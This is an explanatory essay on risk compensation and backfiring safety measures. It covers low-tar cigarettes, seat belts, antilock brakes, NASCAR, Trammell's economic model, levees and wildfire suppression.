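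By the break-even rule, a small increase in smoking would cancel the benefit of filters. Suppose that lung cancer accounts for a third of smoking deaths, and that filters cut lung cancer deaths by 30 per cent but have no effect on other diseases. Total deaths per cigarette then fall by 10 per cent, and an 11 per cent increase in smoking cancels the gain. For someone moving from a medium-tar to a low-tar filter cigarette, the gain appears to be about zero, so if switching delays quitting, it adds to the harm.

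It would have taken much less added harm for low-tar brands to backfire than for the safety lamp, because they seem to have had almost no benefit to outweigh. They could have raised total deaths even if only a small minority of smokers put off quitting because of them. Studies of quitting disagree too much to establish that this happened, and the evidence that the original filter raised deaths is even weaker.

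### What the manufacturers knew

The companies knew about compensation long before health officials changed their advice. In 1961 the head of research at Philip Morris observed that a smoker who switched to a high-filtration cigarette often "winds up smoking more units" to get the same delivery. A 1976 memo at Brown & Williamson, another manufacturer, noted that people who had given up unfiltered cigarettes for their health were getting at least as much nicotine and tar as before. Cummings and colleagues quote both documents.

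In 1999 the US government sued the largest cigarette manufacturers under a racketeering law written to fight organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in August 2006, finding that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public. She found that, as part of this deception, they had presented light and low-tar cigarettes as less harmful to keep people smoking, although they knew that smokers compensated. She barred them from using terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered them to publish corrections. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

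If low-tar cigarettes did backfire, then, it was foreseeable. But the judgment concerned fraud, so the government did not have to prove how many smokers would have quit if the companies had told the truth, and a company that intends to discourage quitting may have little success.

In the Netherlands, the lung cancer patient Anne Marie van Veen and the lawyer Bénédicte Ficq tried to bring a criminal case in 2016, arguing that filter ventilation holes gave false test results. Prosecutors declined the case, and Dutch News (2018) reported that Ficq was appealing the decision.

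### Proposals to ban filters

Today's campaign against filters is mainly about litter. EUalive's *Ban the filter* reported in November 2026 that Brussels, Munich, Dublin, The Hague and other cities were asking the European Union to ban filters of any material. Cigarette butts make up about 30 per cent of the street litter that Brussels collects, and The Hague spends roughly €2 million a year removing them. The EU is revising its main tobacco law and must evaluate its single-use plastics law by July 2027, and campaigners hope to add a ban to one of them.

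RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, concluded in *Ban on cigarette filters can reduce amount of microplastics in environment* that a ban would not harm smokers' health because filters have no proven benefit. Dutch News' *Cabinet rules out national ban on disposable vapes and filters* reports that the Dutch cabinet nevertheless ruled out a national ban in June 2026 because it saw very little legal room for one. Leiden University (2026) had also warned that smokers could buy filtered cigarettes abroad or on the illegal market.

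An EU-wide ban would avoid some of these problems, but governments disagree about it. Germany and Italy opposed one before a World Health Organization conference in November 2025, according to Tobacco Reporter's *EU Considers Cigarette Filter Ban Ahead of WHO COP11, Sparking Industry Concerns*. ASH's *UK government takes world leading steps to enable a ban* reports that the British government added amendments to its Tobacco and Vapes Bill that would let ministers ban the manufacture and sale of filters. The amendments would not impose a ban by themselves.

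British American Tobacco says filters reduce smokers' exposure to some toxins. The Dutch tobacco industry's spokesman, Jan Hein Sträter, told NL Times (2026) that banning filters would in effect ban cigarettes. He has an interest in making a ban sound extreme, but if many people would refuse to smoke without a filter, filters must sustain a good deal of smoking. *Protecting public health and the environment*, which argues for an EU ban, says filters make smoke less irritating and so encourage people to smoke more.

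RIVM's conclusion seems too confident, because filters could have a benefit that has not been proven. Harris and colleagues found a 44 per cent difference in men's lung cancer risk. If removing the filter raised the harm from each cigarette by that much, smoking would have to fall by 31 per cent to make up for it. The true increase is probably smaller, especially once other diseases are counted, but nobody has a good estimate of how much less people would smoke. *Effects of Unfiltered Cigarettes on Smoking Behavior and Toxicant Exposure* sets out a trial that should help, because it has the same people smoke both kinds of cigarette and measures their intake.

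In an interview, *Holes in Cigarette Filters Linked To Increase in Lung Adenocarcinomas*, Song and colleagues proposed that manufacturers keep the filters and remove only the holes. This would not reduce litter, but it fits the health evidence better than a complete ban.

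## Safer cars and riskier driving

Car safety devices do protect people, whereas low-tar cigarettes gave smokers little protection, if any. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) cites estimates that a seat belt cuts the risk of death by 40 to 50 per cent in the front seats of a car and by about 25 per cent in the back. But a driver who feels safe may go faster, follow the car ahead more closely or pay less attention. This behaviour, called risk compensation, can cancel some or all of the benefit.

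A device that cuts deaths per crash by 40 per cent still reduces total deaths among people in cars unless crashes become at least two thirds more common. A driver's seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so they face more danger if belted drivers are more careless.

In 1938 Gibson and Crooks wrote in a psychology journal that more efficient brakes "will not in themselves make driving the automobile any safer". They expected drivers to learn how quickly the new brakes could stop a car and then leave the same relative safety margin as before.

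### Peltzman and the safety rules of the 1960s

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy, a windshield that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. The Chicago economist Sam Peltzman tried to find out how many lives these rules had saved.

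Peltzman used American accident records from 1947 to 1972. He estimated how the death rate before the safety rules had varied with income, speed, alcohol, the number of young drivers, the cost of accidents and a trend over time. He then projected that rate forward and compared it with the actual rate. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He also found that deaths had shifted from people in cars to pedestrians, and that accidents that damaged property had become more common.

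His explanation is that drivers weigh the benefits of fast or careless driving against the risk of death. A safer car lowers that risk, so they drive faster or less carefully, just as people drive further when each mile costs less. The theory does not determine how much of the added safety drivers give up, which could be a small part or all of it.

If Peltzman was right, the rules achieved nothing overall, an outcome Hirschman called futility, but they made matters worse for pedestrians.

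A serious weakness of Peltzman's method is that it attributes to drivers' behaviour the effect of any change after 1965 that pushed deaths up and was missing from his list of causes. His data also stopped in 1972, when many cars on the road had been built before the rules took effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several other researchers had found that belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes.

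In 1984 Crandall and Graham repeated Peltzman's analysis with data up to 1981. They also allowed for the weight of cars and for how much driving took place on rural roads, on limited-access highways and in trucks. According to Vrolix, they found some sign of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars. Their result deserves more weight than Peltzman's because it covers nine more years and accounts for more of the other causes.

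### Do people restore a fixed level of risk?

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. In his theory, drivers continually compare the risk they feel with the risk they are willing to accept, and adjust their driving until the two match. If a new device makes them feel safer, they take more risks until the risk they feel returns to the level they accept.

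If this is right, safety engineering cannot reduce accidents for long. The only lasting way to reduce them is to change how much risk people will accept, for example by rewarding drivers who have not crashed. Risk compensation can be of any size, but Wilde expected it to be virtually complete.

The usual example is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, because drivers felt in danger and drove very carefully. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that insurance claims dropped by 40 per cent for six weeks and then returned to normal, and that deaths were back at their old level after two years. This is good evidence that people drive more carefully when they feel less safe, but weak evidence that they keep to a fixed level of risk. The switch did not permanently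 change how dangerous Swedish roads were, so under almost any theory accidents would have returned to normal once drivers were used to it.

Wilde, in *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, also pointed to seven countries where road deaths per head rose and fell with the economy. He inferred that people accept more risk when driving brings them more benefit. But people also drive more in good times, which would raise deaths per head even if nobody drove differently. Wilde counted extra driving as part of the risk people accept, which makes his theory hard to refute. If deaths fall permanently after a safety measure, he can reply that people must now accept less risk. Critics have complained that he never explained how to measure the level of risk people accept.

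Some laboratory work supports the idea that drivers compensate for changes in danger. *Risk homeostasis theory*, by Hoyes et al., describes a simulation in which people could adjust their driving when the danger changed, and on some measures they more than offset the change. But nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so it is a poor test of how much danger people will accept.

### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes gave researchers a better test. Ordinary brakes can lock the wheels when a driver brakes hard, making the car skid. An antilock system keeps the wheels turning so the driver can still steer. It did very well on test tracks, and in the early 1980s few cars had it.

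Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, describe an experiment in which they randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with and without antilock brakes. They recorded the drivers' accidents from 1981 to 1983 and studied how the drivers behaved in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways drivers compensated for the brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in certain conditions.

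Random assignment matters because, in ordinary traffic, the people who choose a safer car may already be more careful. The two groups of taxi drivers had about the same number of crashes overall, which seems to fit Wilde's theory, but the kinds of crashes differed. Those that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented, so total harm probably fell.

That result comes from a review of the evidence by Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans also compared the 1991 and 1992 versions of seven General Motors models. The 1991 versions had no antilock brakes, and the 1992 versions had them as standard. He used police reports from five states to see whether the newer cars had a smaller share of their crashes on wet roads, where the brakes should help most.

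His figures for Texas show how the method works. Cars with antilock brakes had 579 crashes on wet roads and 3,118 on dry ones. The older versions had 1,219 and 4,865. The ratio of wet to dry crashes was 26 per cent lower with the new brakes. But among all other cars, the ratio was about 10 per cent lower for 1992 models than for 1991 models, for reasons unconnected with brakes. Dividing 0.74 by 0.90 to adjust for this gives 0.82, a reduction of 18 per cent.

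| Type of crash, five states combined | Change with antilock brakes |
|---|---|
| On wet roads | 10% lower |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 22% lower |
| Running into the car ahead, wet roads | 32% lower |
| Being struck from behind, wet roads | 30% higher |
| Rolling over | 39% higher |

These are relative risks, and some come from small samples. Evans calculated that the brakes would prevent about 2 per cent of all crashes, assuming that they made no difference on dry roads and that a fifth of crashes happen on wet ones. This benefit is much smaller than test-track results had suggested.

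Drivers' behaviour explains only some of the shortfall. A car that stops sooner is more likely to be hit from behind by one that cannot, even if its own driver is no more careless than before. Evans also suggested a mechanical reason for the rollovers. A driver who can still steer may miss a tree that would have stopped a skidding car, then leave the road at speed and turn over.

Some direct evidence also suggests riskier driving. Among 213 Norwegian taxis, drivers with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely. When Evans asked audiences and acquaintances, many said they sometimes drove faster because of the brakes, and nobody was confident of ever having driven slower. In Oregon, owners of the antilock models had 18 per cent more speeding convictions relative to other offences. But their cars were also newer, and Evans warned against giving the figure much weight.

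Others told him that without the brakes they would not have driven in bad weather at all. For these drivers the brakes led to more driving, much as the safety lamp led to mining in gassy seams. If they crash as often per mile as before, total crashes rise, although the drivers gain journeys they value.

Evans also cites Canadian insurance data in which claims became 9 per cent less frequent with antilock brakes but 10 per cent more severe. Total losses would therefore have stayed almost the same (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1).

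Later American data show a similar pattern for deaths. Kahane and Dang (2009) evaluated antilock brakes for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*. According to the summary in the Federal Register's *Technical Report on the Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars* (2009), the brakes had close to no net effect on fatal crashes. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13 per cent, and fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads fell by 12 per cent, but fatal crashes in which cars ran off the road rose by 9 per cent. The brakes were quite effective against nonfatal crashes.

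Pedestrians therefore did better, whereas Peltzman had reported that they did worse under the earlier rules. The difference makes sense because better brakes help a driver avoid hitting a pedestrian and a padded dashboard does not.

### Racing drivers

Risk compensation is hard to measure in ordinary traffic because weather, drinking and the mix of vehicles all affect accidents, and researchers rarely know how safe a particular driver feels. Some economists turned to NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation, where similar cars race on the same tracks every year. Russell Sobel said in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that this let him and his co-author see how the same drivers responded as their cars became safer.

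Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that racing drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. According to *Building Speed*, a 10 per cent improvement in car safety led to about 2 per cent more reckless driving in races from 1972 to 1993. The same pattern appeared among five drivers with long careers, so the increase did not come simply from reckless newcomers replacing cautious veterans.

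Contrary to Insurance Journal's headline, the added safety outweighed the riskier driving. If 2 per cent more reckless driving means 2 per cent more crashes, injuries fall to 0.90 × 1.02, or about 92 per cent of their former level, so the riskier driving offsets roughly a fifth of the added safety.

NASCAR's later safety changes fit this pattern. After Dale Earnhardt, the sport's biggest star, died in a crash in 2001, NASCAR cushioned the track walls and strengthened the seats. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* (2006) reported that accidents had since become more common, but that in 3,000 crashes injuries had fallen and nobody had died in competition.

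Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and increased the risk to spectators and pit crews. The new equipment protects the driver but not the people nearby, who are in a similar position to the pedestrians in Peltzman's study.

The clearest case of riskier driving fully offsetting safety improvements comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in the sport between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But racing drivers have unusually strong reasons to trade safety for speed, so their response is a poor guide to how commuters will drive when wearing seat belts.

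### Seat belt laws

Many researchers have looked for signs that belted drivers endanger other people. Vrolix reviews the main studies, and several did find such signs.

Britain required drivers and front-seat passengers to wear seat belts from the end of January 1983. Harvey and Durbin studied monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984, allowing for traffic, petrol prices and the season. They found that casualties among car drivers fell by 23 per cent after the law took effect. Deaths rose by 7.8 per cent among pedestrians and by 13.4 per cent among cyclists, although they accepted that something other than the law might have caused those rises. John Adams, a prominent critic of the law, compared vehicles covered by it with exempt vehicles and also found signs that drivers compensated for wearing belts by taking more risks. Part of the difference between the two groups disappeared when other researchers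 allowed for how far each had travelled.

William Evans and John Graham studied seat-belt laws using data from all 50 American states between 1975 and 1987. They found that the laws cut deaths among people in cars by about 8 per cent. In states where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence, deaths rose by 8.7 per cent among pedestrians, 14.3 per cent among cyclists and 3.4 per cent among motorcyclists.

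Even if the laws caused all of those increases, they would probably still have saved lives overall. Suppose that of every 100 people killed on the roads, 80 are in cars and 20 are outside them. An 8 per cent fall in deaths in cars would prevent about six deaths, and a 10 per cent rise in deaths outside them would add two. The increases are also odd under weak enforcement, because fewer people wear belts when a law is weakly enforced, so drivers have less to compensate for.

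In one study, Calkins and Zlatoper compared 48 states in 1988 and again in 1997, and found that states with stricter seat belt laws tended to have more total road deaths, though the pattern was weaker in 1997. This kind of comparison cannot show whether the laws caused deaths or whether states with dangerous roads were more likely to pass strict laws.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, collected better data. They had figures on how many people wore belts in every American jurisdiction, so they could follow each state as its law and its belt use changed. People may also buckle up more when the roads become more dangerous, which would make belts appear less effective than they are. To deal with this problem, Cohen and Einav concentrated on the changes in belt use caused by the laws.

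Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's 2003 study of US seat belt laws concluded that wearing belts reduces total road deaths, and found no significant support for the idea that belted drivers endanger others. The reduction was significantly smaller than the federal safety agency had estimated. Risk compensation is one possible reason for that gap. Another is that drivers who start wearing a belt when the law requires it may be more careful than those who still refuse, so the law may protect fewer of the people most likely to crash.

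In Cohen and Einav's data, which ran from 1983 to 1997, mandatory seat belt laws were associated with 4 to 6 per cent fewer deaths among people in vehicles. The result has held up. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), Anderson and colleagues reproduced the estimate, then added 22 more years of data and used newer statistical methods. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in the entry *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, gives the updated figure as 5 to 9 per cent for laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt.

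### When drivers compensate

These results conflict less than they seem to, because drivers respond much more to some devices than to others. Drivers can feel good brakes every time they slow down, but they don't feel an airbag in normal driving, and they notice the effect of a belt mainly in a crash. Vrolix cites several studies in which people compensated more for equipment that prevents crashes, such as antilock brakes or studded snow tyres, than for equipment that only reduces injuries.

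The safety researcher James Hedlund proposed four conditions that make compensation likely. The driver must notice the measure, it must affect how the driver feels or how the car handles, and the driver must have both something to gain by changing behaviour and the freedom to change it. Racing drivers meet all four. They know exactly what protection they have, and taking a small risk may win them a race. This helps explain why they respond even to equipment that does nothing until they crash.

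Drivers usually give up part of the safety that a device adds and keep the rest. Antilock brakes come closest to having their benefit fully offset in fatal crashes, though much of that offset may come more from steering than from carelessness. None of the better studies finds that a car safety device raised total deaths. The evidence that these devices shifted some danger to pedestrians is mixed and varies by device.

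### A model in which more safety causes more disasters

The economist Philip Trammell uses a model in *Notes on risk compensation* to show that a fully rational actor can respond to an improvement in safety by taking so much more risk that disaster becomes more likely.

The actor decides how far to push some activity, and C stands for that choice. For a driver it might be speed. (Trammell's own running example is a laboratory deciding how capable an AI model to release.) S stands for how safe the activity is. The activity either goes well or ends in disaster, and the chance that it goes well is

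survival = e^(−C/S)

where e is the constant 2.718. If C is zero, survival is certain. It falls as the actor pushes further and rises as the activity becomes safer. If S doubles, the actor can push twice as far at the same risk.

A disaster is worth nothing to the actor. If all goes well, the payoff is C + k. Trammell measures C by the benefit it brings, so each extra unit of C adds one unit to the payoff. The constant k is what life is worth without the activity, compared with disaster. For most activities k is positive, because staying at home is better than dying in a crash. The expected payoff is the chance of survival times the payoff:

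e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Pushing further makes the prize larger but the chance of collecting it smaller. To find the best choice, take the derivative with respect to C and set it equal to zero:

e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The first factor is never zero, so the bracket must be. That gives C + k = S, or

C = S − k

This applies only when S is greater than k. If S is k or less, even a little of the activity costs more in danger than it brings in benefit, so the actor leaves it alone and survival is certain. Above that point, putting the best choice of C into the survival formula gives

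survival = e^(−(S − k)/S) = e^(−(1 − k/S))

As S grows, k/S shrinks, and the chance of survival goes down.

When k = 1 and safety is S = 1, the actor does nothing and there is no chance of disaster. At S = 2 the best choice is C = 1, which carries about a 39 per cent chance of disaster. Doubling safety to S = 4 makes C = 3 the best choice and raises the chance of disaster to about 53 per cent.

Doubling S halves the danger of each unit of activity, so by the break-even rule the remedy backfires only if activity more than doubles. Here it triples, because the danger had greatly limited the actor's activity and the improvement removed much of the reason for that restraint.

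The actor's choice is rational, because the larger prize outweighs the larger risk and its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89. A remedy can therefore backfire and still leave the person who uses it better off. Anyone who shares in the disaster but not in the prize is much worse off.

If k is zero, so that doing without the activity is as bad as disaster, the chance of survival is e^(−1), or about 0.37, however safe the activity becomes. The level of risk is then fixed, as in Wilde's theory, although the actor has no target level of risk and only weighs costs and benefits. More safety raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning that the actor prefers disaster to doing without the activity.

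### A limit on the activity, and the case of aviation

In practice, the gains from pushing further run out, although in the model so far the actor can always gain more. A commuter who could drive at any speed in perfect safety would still save no more than the time the commute takes now. Trammell represents this with an upper limit on C.

Suppose the limit is 3 and k is still 1. The actor behaves as before until S reaches 4, when C reaches its limit of 3. C cannot rise after that, so any further safety reduces the danger.

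| Safety (S) | Best C, no limit | Survival | Best C, limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

With the limit, the chance of survival follows a U shape. It starts at 1, falls while added safety leads the actor to go further, and rises once the actor has nothing left to gain by doing so. Whether an improvement backfires depends on where it starts and how large it is. Raising S from 2 to 5 lowers the chance of survival from 0.61 to 0.55, but raising S from 2 to 10 increases it to 0.74.

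Trammell's example of the U shape is aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in air crashes than do now. Early safety improvements increased the number of crashes because they made flying worthwhile. Once flying was common, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. Airlines had little reason to respond by flying more recklessly, since that would save passengers only a few minutes and perhaps a little money.

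Total deaths from airline accidents worldwide are also far lower each year than they were in the early 1970s, although many times more people fly, so the fall in the second half of the U is real. Deaths had to rise in the first half almost by definition, since nobody can die in an air crash without flying. That rise also doesn't account for the people who would have died making the same journeys by road or sea.

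Some people may compensate more than others because they have more to gain from taking risks. A racing driver always has a lot to gain by going slightly faster, since it may win the race, and is held back mainly by the danger. An ordinary motorist has less to gain, and an airline pilot almost nothing. Trammell therefore expects compensation to be strongest in racing and weakest in flying. The racing and seat belt studies fit his prediction that racing drivers compensate more than ordinary motorists, but he offers no measurements of how pilots respond.

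Trammell also applies the idea to heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol largely because its danger keeps most people away. He thinks that if heroin became exactly as safe as alcohol, it would eventually become more popular than alcohol is now and kill more people. This is a guess about demand, and the law also keeps people away from heroin, but the example shows what it means to be far below the limit.

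### What the result depends on

In the model, added safety can backfire only if the actor would rather go without than suffer a disaster, and if danger is keeping the actor well below the limit. If either condition fails, more safety does some good. Trammell thinks the second condition often fails, which is one reason safety measures usually work.

The sharp limit is a simplification, because it implies that the actor responds fully to every improvement until C reaches 3 and then not at all. In reality the benefits of pushing further shrink gradually, and making aeroplanes safer probably always leads somebody to fly a little more.

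The survival formula matters too. In e^(−C/S), a higher S lets the actor choose a higher C at the same risk. Other formulas can have the same property. If survival is 1 − C²/S and k is zero, the best choice of C keeps survival at exactly two thirds, whatever S is. Trammell says that his results also hold for S/(C + S), but the backfire is more extreme there. Once S exceeds k, raising C always increases the expected payoff, so only a limit on C prevents near-certain disaster.

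Some safety measures give drivers no reason to speed up. A device that protects people well at moderate speeds but hardly at all at high ones makes moderate driving more attractive compared with fast driving, so it may persuade some drivers to slow down. Trammell recommends looking for safety work of this kind.

Another assumption of the model is that the actor knows how safe the activity is. If the actor thinks it is twice as safe as it is, the choice that seems best to the actor is C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and S = 2, the actor chooses 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61. At S = 4, the chance is 0.17 instead of 0.47. Overconfidence makes disaster more likely at both levels of S, but with or without it, real improvements in safety lower the chance of survival.

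The effect on survival can change direction if people's estimate of safety rises faster or slower than safety itself. An announcement that raises confidence without raising S does only harm, which is what critics say happened with low-tar cigarettes. Underestimating an improvement helps. Suppose the actor's estimate of safety grows only as the square root of S, so that when S reaches 16 the actor believes it is 4. Survival then falls to 0.78 at S = 4 but recovers to 0.83 at S = 16 and 0.91 at S = 100, even without any limit on C. This would explain why riskier driving offsets little of the protection from devices that drivers rarely notice.

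Trammell also simplifies by leaving out the actor's own precautions. If other people make an activity safer, the actor may also spend less on safety, which would undo some of the improvement even if no one took more risks.

Finally, the model leaves out any delay between an improvement and the response to it. If S rose from 2 to 4 and C stayed at 1 for a few years, the chance of survival would rise from 0.61 to 0.78, then fall to 0.47 when C reached 3. An enforced speed limit that kept C at 1 would make the gain permanent.

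Trammell uses this delay to defend risk compensation against the many studies that find little of it. Drivers may need years to notice that their friends are surviving crashes, and governments may be slow to raise speed limits in response to safer cars, so a study that ends early would miss most of the effect. He also cites a well-known thought experiment: if governments banned seat belts and fixed a metal spike to every steering wheel, pointing at the driver's chest, people would obviously drive more carefully.

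The thought experiment of a spike on the steering wheel shows that drivers must compensate for danger to some extent, but it is little help in predicting how they respond to ordinary changes. Drivers may take time to adjust, which is a fair objection to short studies, whether they are cited by Peltzman's critics or his supporters. The objection is weaker for seat belts, because Anderson and colleagues followed the American laws up to 2019, more than thirty years after the first states passed them, and found that the estimated saving in lives had not shrunk.

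## Levees, fire suppression and reformulated opioids: harm delayed or moved

A driver with better brakes may start taking risks within weeks, but the response to a levee, an earth bank that keeps a river off the land beside it, can take decades. Small floods used to discourage people from building on that land. Once the levee stops those floods, a town grows there, and a flood high enough to top the levee can do far more damage than any before it. Putting out every small forest fire creates a similar risk, because the dead wood those fires would have burned piles up.

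Other remedies move harm instead of delaying it. In 2010 the maker of the painkiller OxyContin made its pills hard to crush, to make them difficult to snort or inject. Some people who had been using the pills this way switched to heroin.

### Building behind levees

In 1936 Congress made flood control a federal responsibility, and army engineers began to build dams and levees on a large scale. In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), the geographer Gilbert White objected to relying on them. Rivers overflow naturally, he argued, but "flood losses are largely acts of man", because people decide what to build on land that floods. Levees encourage them to build more there, which geographers now call the levee effect. White did not oppose levees, but he wanted officials to weigh them against other measures, including flood warnings, insurance, sturdier buildings and limits on building near rivers.

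After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, Congress approved a larger system of levees. The planning scholar Raymond Burby reported in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006) that the engineers expected 79 per cent of the benefits to come from new development on the protected land. Builders put up tens of thousands of homes there. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina broke through the defences and flooded about four fifths of the city. Bad engineering was also to blame, because several floodwalls gave way before the water reached their tops.

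Even a disastrous flood may not stop construction on a floodplain. The geologist Nicholas Pinter calculated in 2005 that developers around St. Louis had built 28,000 new homes on land that was under water during the Mississippi flood of 1993.

These examples cannot show how much development a levee adds, because people also build on flood plains without levees. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, compared flood plains across the United States with their surrounding counties. After levees were built, urban growth sped up by 62 per cent on the flood plains and by 29 per cent in the counties. The growth rate on the protected land therefore rose by about a quarter relative to the counties (1.62 / 1.29 ≈ 1.26). Levees may not have caused all of this increase, because governments tend to build them where they expect growth.

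### One flood that decides the total

Suppose a flood plain holds property worth $100 million. The river floods every year and does $1 million of damage, and once in fifty years a great flood destroys 40 per cent of the property. The town then builds a levee that stops the yearly floods but not the great one. People build until the property is worth $500 million, and in the fiftieth year the great flood comes over the levee.

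| | No levee | Levee |
|---|---|---|
| Property on the flood plain | $100 million | $500 million |
| Damage from fifty yearly floods | $50 million | none |
| Damage from the great flood | $40 million | $200 million |
| Total damage | $90 million | $200 million |

Over fifty years, the levee more than doubles total flood damage compared with having no levee, and all the damage behind it comes from a flood in the fiftieth year. Anyone checking the records a year earlier would call the levee a complete success, because it had saved $49 million with no flood damage.

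Over the fifty years, floods destroy 90 cents of every dollar of property without the levee and 40 cents with it. The levee therefore increases total damage only if it leads to more than 2.25 times as much property as there would be without it (0.90 / 0.40). Fivefold growth is well above that, but some of the growth might have happened anyway. If property would have doubled anyway, floods would have caused $180 million in damage without the levee, so the levee added only $20 million.

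A breach can also be worse than an ordinary flood of the same height, because the water arrives suddenly and people have stopped preparing for floods. If the great flood destroys 60 per cent of the property behind the levee instead of 40, the threshold drops to 1.5.

Ding and colleagues measured an effect too small to reach either threshold. Property that grows by 2 per cent a year for fifty years ends up at 2.7 times its original value. At 2.5 per cent, a quarter faster, it ends up at 3.4 times, which is only about 1.3 times as much. In this example, a typical levee still reduces total damage. The danger is greatest where a levee opens up land that hardly anybody would otherwise have built on, as in the low-lying eastern parts of New Orleans.

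A higher levee does much better. If only a one-in-500-year flood can top it, the chance of that happening within fifty years is about one in ten. If such a flood destroyed 60 per cent of the $500 million, the average loss would be about $30 million, a third of the loss with no levee, but there would still be a one-in-ten chance of losing $300 million.

Levees also reduce harm overall where a city already stands on the flood plain and cannot easily move, or where the law limits new building behind them. The Netherlands relies on very high standards. After a North Sea flood killed 1,836 people there in 1953, the government strengthened the sea defences and designed those along the most crowded coast for a storm expected once in 10,000 years. Millions more people now live behind them, and no comparable flood has followed, though seventy years is far too short to test such a standard. American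 rules are laxer. Homeowners need not buy flood insurance if they live behind an approved levee that can hold back a one-in-100-year flood, but the chance of a flood at least that large during a thirty-year mortgage is 26 per cent.

All these sums leave out the neighbours. A levee narrows the river's path, which can raise the water upstream and on the opposite bank.

### Putting out every fire

In August 1910, fires burned about three million acres of Idaho and Montana in two days and killed more than eighty people. The US Forest Service then set out to stop every fire it could, and in 1935 it told crews to control each new one by ten o'clock the next morning. It dropped that rule in the 1970s, but crews still contain 97 to 99 per cent of American fires before they reach 121 hectares (300 acres), according to figures cited in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts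 of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024).

The usual criticism of fire suppression is that it lets fuel build up. In dry pine forests, frequent mild fires once burned off grass, dead branches and saplings without killing most of the large trees. When crews put out those fires, the fuel stays, and a later fire can burn hot enough to climb into the treetops. Cold, high-elevation forests have always burned rarely and severely, so suppression has changed them much less.

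Suppression also changes which fires people see, even if no extra fuel builds up. Crews can put out a mild fire on a still, damp day but not an intense one in a hot wind, so most fires that escape are extreme. Kreider and colleagues call this the suppression bias.

Suppose that in one summer ninety mild fires would burn 100 hectares each and ten extreme fires would burn 900 hectares each. Each type would then account for half of the 18,000 hectares burned. If crews put out all the mild fires and none of the extreme ones, the share of burned area due to extreme fires doubles from 50% to 100%, but no additional hectare burns severely and the total area burned halves.

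There are almost no forests where nobody fights fire, so the researchers simulated millions of fires to measure the bias. They ran each fire under several policies, keeping its weather, fuel and starting day the same. Under one policy nobody intervened, and under the most aggressive, crews reached each fire within an hour. Under a third, which the researchers call progressive suppression, crews let mild fires burn and concentrated on more intense ones. The researchers then represented up to 240 years of climate change or fuel accumulation by making the forest drier or adding fuel.

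| Result | No suppression | Maximum suppression | Progressive suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each fire that burned severely | baseline | more than double | 15–17% lower |
| Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 | 14 | 44 |
| Years for burned area to double as fuel builds up | 94 | 19 | 133 |

In the model, maximum fire suppression raised average fire severity as much as 102 years of climate change did. It also concentrated the damage in the largest 1 per cent of fires, which accounted for 91 per cent of the area burned, compared with 4 per cent without suppression. In the United States, the largest 1 per cent of real fires account for 98 per cent of the area burned.

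Kreider and colleagues accept that suppression still reduces the total area burned. Their model compares each fire with the same fire left unsuppressed, so fighting a fire in it can only make that fire smaller. The doubling times are short partly because the starting area is small, since an increase from one hectare to two is as much a doubling as an increase from 100 to 200.

The model also leaves out fuel buildup, the main way suppression could make fires worse. Each simulated fire starts afresh, so stopping one adds no fuel for the next. The researchers reasonably say that this makes their estimate of the harm conservative. Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. The simulated forest is one continuous slope of even fuel, so a fire never reaches a river, a road or last year's burn, and the model probably exaggerates how far fires would spread if nobody fought them.

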